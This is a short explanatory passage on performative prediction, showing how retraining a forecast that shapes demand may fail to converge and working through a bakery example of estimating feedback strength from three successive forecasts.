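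Retraining may also never settle on one policy. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that this can happen when a decision depends on whether a prediction exceeds a threshold. For example, if a traffic app sends everyone to the road that was faster yesterday, that road becomes the slower one, and the advice changes every day. Replaying each day's data would recommend the road that will be slower the next day.

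*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* shows how to calculate the strength of the feedback from three consecutive models when demand responds linearly to the forecast and nothing else changes. The bread shop's forecasts were 12, 13 and 13.75. The second increase is 0.75 times the first, so the strength of the feedback is 0.75, and the part of demand that does not depend on the forecast is 13 − 0.75 × 12 = 4. The shop can now predict demand for an order of 20 without having tried it.

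Outside changes easily distort this calculation. If demand had also risen by half a loaf for unrelated reasons before the last retraining, the third forecast would have been 14.25, and the shop would have estimated the strength of the feedback at 1.25, which is strong enough to stop retraining from converging. The shop could separate the two effects by ordering random amounts in different weeks, though some bread would go unsold.
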